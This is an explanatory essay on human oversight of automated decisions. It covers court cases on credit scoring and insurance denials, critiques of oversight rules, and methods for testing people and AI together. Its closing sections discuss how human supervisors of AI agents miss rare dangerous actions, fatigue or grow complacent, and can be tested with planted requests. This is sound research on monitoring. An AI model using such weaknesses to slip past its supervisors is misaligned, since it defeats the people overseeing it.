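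The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges therefore held that the score was a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. They saw that OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA could say that the bank had decided, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

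After this ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by showing that a person handles the case later, but it is unclear how heavily that person must rely on the score for the article to apply. The threshold comparison that researchers used on the Stanford wards is one way to check. If a bank lends to 90% of applicants just above its cut-off and 5% of those just below, its loan officers add very little. If the rates are 60% and 55%, something other than the cut-off decides most cases. The law may change, since proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

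### Who decided to end the care?

An American lawsuit over a tool called nH Predict raises a similar question. The insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages coverage for patients who move from hospital to a nursing facility, and nH Predict estimates how many days they will need to stay.

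UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which a physician makes every denial. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities. They can approve coverage but cannot deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who review the patient's clinical information before deciding. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, also said the tool is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

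The health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Its report relied on internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an employee's average, 30 such patients could together stay six days longer than projected, so one patient who needed an extra week would exceed the allowance for all 30.

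Both accounts could be true. A coordinator under pressure to match the projection can help bring about a denial without the power to issue one, by no longer approving more days and referring the case to a physician. The physician may then judge the clinical record honestly, but the algorithm has already influenced which patients are considered for denial and when. It would help to know how often medical directors extend coverage in such cases, and whether denials became more common after naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019. If they did not, the tool may have made little difference to what the insurer's staff did.

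Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The remaining dispute is whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The duty to have a human decide comes from the insurer's own contract, so an insurer that had promised less might not have faced these claims.

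Employees' pay and disciplinary records could be highly relevant, because they might show what happened to staff who missed the target. UnitedHealth called them irrelevant and objected to handing them over. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the patients' requests at least partly in six of seven disputed categories of documents, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, shows that the two sides were arguing over a new defence and that the motions for a class action were still to come. The court had not yet decided whether the tool had replaced physicians' judgement.

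### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 does. Others insist that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice, or require human input to be "meaningful". His argument can be put in four steps:

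1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that people oversee them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably, because they follow bad advice and also reject good advice.
3. The condition therefore leaves much of the risk in place.
4. It also makes the algorithm look safe and gives the agency somebody else to blame, so the overseer becomes a moral crumple zone.

The second step is a problem for each approach. An employee who approves everything can satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions. Letting officials depart from the advice helps only if they can tell when it is wrong, and calling their input meaningful does not give them that ability. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's charge that oversight policies create "a loophole" through which agencies can adopt flawed algorithms. Its title compares vague talk of a "human in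 the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject the algorithm before anyone used it. This would shift the burden of proof from busy caseworkers using the algorithm to the agency proposing it.

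The second step of Green's argument is too broad. People often outperform a poor algorithm, and when they did in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, people and AI working together did better on average than either alone. But such averages can hide cases like those that misled the nurses in Ohio.

Effective oversight depends heavily on the overseer's working conditions. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites research that names four requirements: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. Working conditions seem to have helped at Stanford, where meetings followed alerts. UnitedHealth's medical directors have the training and formal authority to disagree with nH Predict, but an outsider would need to know whether they also have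 the time and freedom to do so.

Appeals are another reason to keep people involved. A patient who appeals is strongly motivated to find the mistake and may bring evidence that was missing from the file. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% rate can't be applied to the other 99,800 denials. Even so, appeals can't replace a careful first decision if so few patients appeal.

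Oversight might also deter bad decisions, because an official who has to sign a decision has a reason to ask questions, and a manager who wants to use a bad tool has to find someone willing to sign. This reply has the least support, since the strike on Minab went through many approvals.

Green's objection therefore holds against rules that require only a person's presence. It is weaker against a rule that guarantees reviewers time, information and authority. But an agency would have to test its reviewers to know whether they were effective, and Green wants agencies to produce that kind of evidence. His proposal suits public bodies better than banks or insurers, which do not answer to voters.

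### How much involvement a rule can demand

Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to distinguish three degrees of human involvement, according to how often a person's answer can change the result. In trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In endpoint action, the person makes one real choice at the end. In involved interaction, the person answers several questions from the machine along the way, and the answers shape the result. The examples in the table are theirs.

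| Degree | Example: planning a car journey | What an inspector could check | What is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The driver accepts or rejects one route | Whether the stop control works | Whether anyone would use it in time |
| Endpoint action | The driver picks one of several routes | How often people depart from the top suggestion | Whether they thought about the choice |
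| Involved interaction | The driver helps decide when to leave, where to stop and what to prioritise | Whether a different answer changes the result | Which answer was to blame if the result does harm |

A person who formally makes the final decision, a role called endpoint action, may in practice only be monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues read the SCHUFA case this way because the bank formally made the final choice but nearly always followed the credit score. They argue that the law should push companies towards involved interaction, in which the machine's questions to the person reveal something about how it reaches a result. They accept that this makes blame harder to assign, because the person's contributions are harder to separate from the machine's.

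Asking people to approve more decisions does not guarantee more control, because approval fatigue can lead them to approve without checking. Counting how often reviewers overrule the machine is not enough to show that they are checking its work either. Suppose an inspector plants ten errors among 1,000 files, and two reviewers each reject ten files. Both have overruled the machine 1% of the time, but if one caught nine of the planted errors and the other caught only one, only the first is reviewing effectively.

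### Negligence and state rules

In the United States, judges and juries may end up setting much of the standard in negligence cases. Under a common test called the Learned Hand formula, it is negligent to leave out a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose a hospital could remove a 2% chance of a $5 million loss by spending $50,000 on extra reviewers. The expected loss of $100,000 is more than the reviewers would cost, so failing to hire them would be negligent. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the formula fails when an overseer has to verify something people can't perceive, such as a tumour that only the AI can detect. No amount of effort would then be enough, and a court might conclude that the overseer had done nothing wrong. That may be fair to the doctor,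 but it doesn't settle whether the hospital should have used the tool that way.

Htin would place clearer duties on the companies involved. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around human limits and train staff for the system's failures. A court using a risk score, for instance, could have judges write down their reasoning before they see the score. If an AI caused unexplained harm, courts would presume that its developer had been negligent unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised standard. Both developers and deployers would have to monitor the system and report failures.

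The presumption would help victims who can't inspect the software, but the defence could become a formality, as human review can. A developer might have complete risk-management documents for a product whose users never catch its errors. Htin notes that Texas already protects developers who comply with a nationally recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. Such a defence would serve the public better if the standard required developers to test the product with the people who will use it.

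Several states have written rules for their own agencies. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states building up measures such as inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer can refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another qualified professional makes the decision. An insurer organised the way UnitedHealth describes could meet that requirement and still give its coordinators a target based on an algorithm.

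Spatola warns that lawmakers may confuse human presence with human judgement. In his research, people relied more on AI that gave them direct answers, and this reliance later made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect a system's failures after using it repeatedly. A check in the first week, while caseworkers still read every file closely, could miss the problem.

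## Testing people and AI as one system

To learn whether its reviewers catch an AI's errors, an agency has to test the reviewers and the AI together. Most tests take the cheaper approach of measuring people and the model separately. The model answers a set of questions by itself, and its developer compares its score with that of people who worked without it. Neither score reliably predicts how well people and the model will perform together.

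Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, showed how large the difference can be. They gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of patients and asked which conditions each patient might have and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had decided the right answers beforehand. Some participants used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

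Working alone from the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which had no LLM. The pairs did worse than either the people or the models alone, which is joint harm in the strict sense, though the patients were invented. People with and without an LLM did about equally well at choosing what to do.

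In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. Even when a model suggested a correct condition, many users did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested about two wrong conditions for every right one, and users were poor at telling them apart. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

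Testing the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions would not have revealed any of this. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of those questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

A more accurate AI can make the team of person and AI less effective. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to evaluate AI, cites research in which this happened because people found the AI's mistakes harder to predict. Suppose a program misreads 10% of scans, all of them blurred. Its user has learned to check blurred scans and catches nine errors in ten, so errors remain in 1% of scans. An update then halves the program's errors but scatters them among clear scans too. The user no longer knows which scans to check and catches only one error in five, so errors remain in 4% of scans.

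### Joint activity testing, step by step

Rayo, Morey and their colleagues developed joint activity testing, the method behind the nurse experiment, to measure such effects. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of approaches to design, it grew out of research on joint cognitive systems, the tradition of Hollnagel and Woods. For a hospital warning score, a test could go like this:

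1. The testers collect real cases of rising difficulty, from a patient who is plainly stable to one whose signs conflict.
2. They check how well the AI does on each case, and choose some on which it is right, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it is badly wrong.
3. Nurses judge the cases with and without the AI. No nurse judges the same case both ways, since they might remember it.
4. The testers report the results for good, mediocre and bad AI output separately.

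Testing people and AI together only on easy tasks can hide a problem. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams did significantly better overall than teams with an AI member, but not on easy tasks.

The testers also have to look for bad AI output deliberately, because a random sample may contain none. If a score is badly wrong for one patient in 50, a nurse who judges ten random patients has an 82% chance of seeing no bad scores (0.98¹⁰). The hospital needs its own records to learn how often such errors occur.

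Users can misjudge how much an AI helps them, so the effect needs to be measured directly. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods cite a 2025 METR study in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

They also report that every tool they have tested looked impressive by itself, but that every joint test revealed significant vulnerabilities. They have an interest in promoting their own method, but they acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than an automated test and takes expertise to plan. They warn against simply patching the failures a test finds, because no test finds them all and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather use the results to help staff recognise failures and recover from them.

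### How an average hides failures

As with the nurses' warning score, an average can hide the cases in which an AI misleads people. It can even rise while those cases get worse. Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and improves people's judgement by 60% in those cases. In the other 5%, it makes their judgement 110% worse. The average effect is a gain of 51.5%:

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = 57 − 5.5 = 51.5

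Now suppose an update makes the AI right in 96% of cases but makes its remaining errors more convincing, so that they worsen judgement by 150%. The average rises slightly to 51.6%, even though the amount subtracted for bad cases grows from 5.5 to 6.

Real data can show the same pattern. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people answer 3,957 questions like those that arise in supervising AI, such as whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a model is lying. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted. In one condition, an AI offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each.

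| Questions | People without AI | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Those the AI got wrong when working alone | 36.7% correct | 20.6% correct |

The overall result hardly changed because people with AI did 7.3 points better on the questions the AI got right. But a supervisor is most useful where the AI is wrong. The AI alone was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so unaided people could have corrected it on 12.7% of all questions (0.347 × 0.367), and people with AI on only about 7%. When the AI instead helped by splitting each question into smaller tasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5% but fell by a similar amount on the questions the AI got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the AI's help may explain part of the difference.

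### Looking for dangerous actions in advance

Joint activity testing needs a tool that people can try. A hazard analysis needs only a description of how the tool will work, so it can start before anyone builds it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted Leveson's method of hazard analysis to AI. It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, within the part of the system they can control.
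2. They draw the control loops: who or what acts on what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, or to take it at the wrong time.
4. They ask how each dangerous case could come about, and write a safety requirement to prevent it.

One of their examples is a Dutch program that warns clinicians when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The losses they listed included the death or injury of a baby, wasted time, and harm to the physician's reputation. For an alarm like this, the third and fourth steps might produce the following:

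| The alarm | Danger | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds for a healthy baby | Needless blood tests, and staff who take later alarms less seriously | The threshold is too low | The hospital tracks the share of false alarms and adjusts the threshold |
| Stays silent while sepsis develops | A clinician takes the silence as reassurance and postpones a test | A sensor has come loose, but the screen looks normal | The screen shows when data are missing |
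| Sounds too late | Treatment starts no earlier than it would have without the program | The program relies on signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis | Developers remove such data before training |

Rismani and colleagues identified the mistake behind the late alarm, in which developers choose data that reveal a clinician's suspicions. A program with this fault could score very well on an ordinary accuracy test using old records, because a doctor's suspicion is a good predictor of sepsis. On the ward, however, it would sound the alarm when the doctor was already at the cot. Developers would find the fault by asking, "When would this alarm be too late?"

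To draw the diagram of control loops, the analysts must also decide who is in charge. Clinicians who may ignore the alarm control how it affects treatment. But if the hospital requires a blood test after every alarm, the program partly controls the clinicians, and its false alarms matter more.

Older methods of safety analysis suit AI less well. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers developed many of them for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. A pump's motor, for example, wears out after a certain number of hours on average. Software fails because of its design and tends to fail again whenever the same conditions return, as Uber's did whenever it relabelled an object. A low failure rate on one ward is therefore weak evidence of how often the software will fail on a ward with different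 patients.

Khlaaf argues that developers must first define the conditions in which an AI is supposed to work, as makers of self-driving cars do for roads and weather. A general chatbot has no such limits, and nobody can assess the risks of every possible use. In practice, a hospital or anyone else who puts the model to a particular use has to do much of the analysis.

Hazard analysis can't estimate how often a danger will arise, and its results depend on what the analysts think of and consider important. Rismani and colleagues add that it takes time and expertise, and that describing every relationship as control and feedback misses interactions such as a nurse and a doctor persuading each other. They also warn that a careless analysis can give false reassurance. They showed that the method can be applied to three quite different AI systems, but they didn't show that using it prevents accidents.

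### What a trial with people can establish

To measure how much harm an AI adds, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns who gets to use it. In a trial that tests for misuse, finding that the AI made no difference is reassuring, but a badly designed trial can easily produce that result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists many ways this can happen, and the table includes several.

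| Design choice | What can go wrong | What "no difference" might then mean |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Its members use AI anyway | Both groups had AI |
| Participants | Students stand in for professionals or attackers | AI doesn't help students |
| Number of people | Too few succeed in either group | AI may help a lot, but the trial couldn't detect it |
| Length | The task takes an hour | People had no time to learn the tool, or to grow careless with it |
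| Model version | The developer updates the model midway | The result describes a mixture of two models |

It is getting harder to keep control groups from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI answers and that participants can use a chatbot outside study hours. It adds that rewards may strongly affect performance. If participants gain nothing by succeeding, they may do worse than a highly motivated attacker.

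Contamination also increases the number of people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial needs about 79 people per group to detect the difference. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI, that group's success rate rises to 25%, the gap narrows to 15 points, and the trial needs about 149 people per group. Trials also need more people when success is rare. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 people per group, several times as many as the biology trial had.

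*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the 79 to about 133. A stricter level reduces the risk of reporting an effect that isn't there, but with a fixed number of participants it raises the risk of missing a real one, which may be the worse mistake in a misuse trial. The guidelines also recommend reporting the whole range of effects consistent with the data, which helps with this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly recommends that researchers state plainly what a small trial could not have shown.

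Others doubt that such studies should aim for statistical proof. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues, after a trial run with volunteers, that researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. On this view, regulators rarely need a single yes-or-no answer. The biology trial described earlier supports both sides. Researchers learned only from its transcripts and notebooks that bad advice had caused many of the failures, but they needed the control group to learn that people with AI finished no more often than people without it.

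In a hospital, randomly assigning individual patients may not keep the comparison groups separate, because a nurse who sees warnings for some patients may watch the others differently. Trials can avoid this by assigning whole groups, such as wards. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial that did this with the CONCERN warning system. CONCERN calculates a risk score every hour, partly from how often nurses check on a patient, since nurses tend to look in more often when something worries them.

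Testing CONCERN only on old records could have missed a dangerous feedback loop. If nurses visited patients with low scores less often, those scores would fall further. The results of a trial on working wards include the effects of any such loop. Sarah Rossetti, the lead researcher, says the system led to faster treatment and saved lives.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that developers evaluate AI at three levels. The table applies these levels to a chatbot that gives medical advice.

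| Level | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model does by itself | Does it name the right condition from a full description? |
| Human interaction | What happens when people use it | Do its users recognise when they need an ambulance? |
| Systemic impact | What happens when it becomes part of society | Do emergency departments see more needless visits, or fewer patients who come too late? |

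Bean and colleagues tested at the levels of capability and human interaction, and found that results at one level did not predict results at the other. There is no reason to think a trial with individual users would predict the effect on emergency departments any better. If a chatbot sent 2% more of its users to hospital, the increase would be hard to detect in a trial of 1,000 people, but a country's ambulance service might notice it.

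Weidinger and colleagues found that most evaluations tested only what the model could do, and that is still broadly true. AI companies and government institutes do test people and AI together, but mostly to measure misuse, as in the biology trials. Audits of a whole system, including the organisation around the model, are uncommon.

*Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) also argues that the "system" under test should include the people whose actions affect how it performs. It adds that testing usually comes late in development, when changes are difficult. If CENTCOM had run a test before the war with a few outdated records planted among the targets, it might have found that some staff expected Maven to catch outdated records.

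Kulveit and colleagues want to make joint testing routine for ordinary work too. As a first step, they propose giving real software problems to four groups: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. The first two groups would provide the baselines needed to identify joint harm. They would also test people without AI before and after the session to see whether their own skills had changed. The proposal has no results yet. Their motive is partly economic, since they believe that testing AI alone encourages companies to build systems that replace people.

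### Cost, delay and the choice of participants

Testing with people costs more than running a set of questions, but the cost varies widely. Shi and colleagues paid participants $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, 400 people would cost $6,000. The biology trial offered each of its 153 participants 156 hours in the laboratory, which would cost about $360,000 at the same rate, excluding staff, equipment and materials. Nurses and radiologists cost far more per hour than online workers. Good trials also need ethical review and informed consent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no ethics review or explicit consent procedure.

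Kulveit and colleagues suggest spending the testing budget in stages. Testers would run cheap tests on every model by itself, put promising designs through quick trials with stand-ins for users, and recruit real participants only for systems close to release. This is sensible for a hospital tool that changes once a year, but harder for a chatbot whose developer releases a new model every few months.

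Results also go out of date, as those of the biology trial did. Bean and colleagues published their results in February 2026, after people had moved on from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models may ask more questions when a user leaves out a symptom, so the 34.5% figure shouldn't be applied to them. But a second trial can reuse the scenarios and the marking scheme, which makes it cheaper than the first. Testers can also check any new model quickly by giving it the incomplete messages that real users wrote in the transcripts and seeing whether it asks for what is missing.

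Participants may also be unlike the people who will use the AI, as when a trial recruits students or paid online workers to test a tool meant for nurses or frightened parents. Kulveit and colleagues note that people differ in how skilled they are at working with AI, and suggest measuring this skill first. If a trial recruits only skilled users, its results may overstate both how well a hospital tool will work and how much harm beginners could do by misusing AI. No sample removes this problem, but if a trial reports results separately for each type of user, a hospital can look at the figures for the users most like its own staff.

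### Can software stand in for the users?

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems look better than they are when they are tested with an LLM playing the user. This kind of testing is tempting because it saves time and money, and a developer could run thousands of simulated conversations overnight.

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with an LLM playing the patient. The models scored better with simulated patients than with real people. The simulated results also varied less and were only weakly related to the human ones. A developer who relied on the simulations would have overestimated how well the models work with real people, and might have picked the wrong model.

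*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM user simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity. As a result, agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback.

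Simulated users cause errors in both directions, so a developer can't correct a test score by subtracting a few points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. They matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a product could pass the test and still work poorly for these customers.

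Kulveit and colleagues, who favour developing simulated users, accept that current ones probably show too little fatigue, emotion and bias. This is a more serious problem when testing for joint harm, because tiredness and misplaced trust are what turn a wrong score into a wrong decision. Testers who use a simulated supervisor that never gets bored can't discover that real supervisors stop reading after 50 requests.

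Simulated users may also miss the same things as the model under test. On a scale from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical errors), Shi and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models from different companies. Those models were not imitating people, so the comparison is indirect. Still, an LLM in the role of a nurse might miss the same patients as the warning score, or catch errors that a nurse would miss.

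Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults early. *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations* (2026) recommends them for early design decisions, as a complement to studies with people. If an agent can't complete a booking even for a patient, cooperative customer, simulated users can reveal the fault without a 400-person study.

### When the AI does nearly all the work

The last objection is that joint testing will matter less as agents take over the work from people. AISI's researchers gave a model an objective and watched it compromise a whole network. They would have learned little more about the danger by adding a human partner. Testing the AI alone is the right approach when the attacker only gives it an objective.

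Testing an agent alone is not enough if it has a supervisor. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many of the agent's errors the supervisor detects, and whether the supervisor's attention lasts. Anthropic did this for a single session in an experiment with planted dangerous commands. A fuller test would start earlier, when the user writes the instructions and decides which files and accounts the agent can reach, because those choices limit the damage if the supervisor later misses something.

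Better agents also make supervisors harder to test. If an agent makes one dangerous request in 10,000, testers would have to wait weeks for a supervisor to face one, so they need to plant some. But a supervisor who sees a planted request every hour will learn to expect them and be more alert than one who has seen nothing go wrong for a month. In the most realistic test, each supervisor would see a single planted request after weeks of ordinary work. That test would need hundreds of supervisors, since each would provide only one result.
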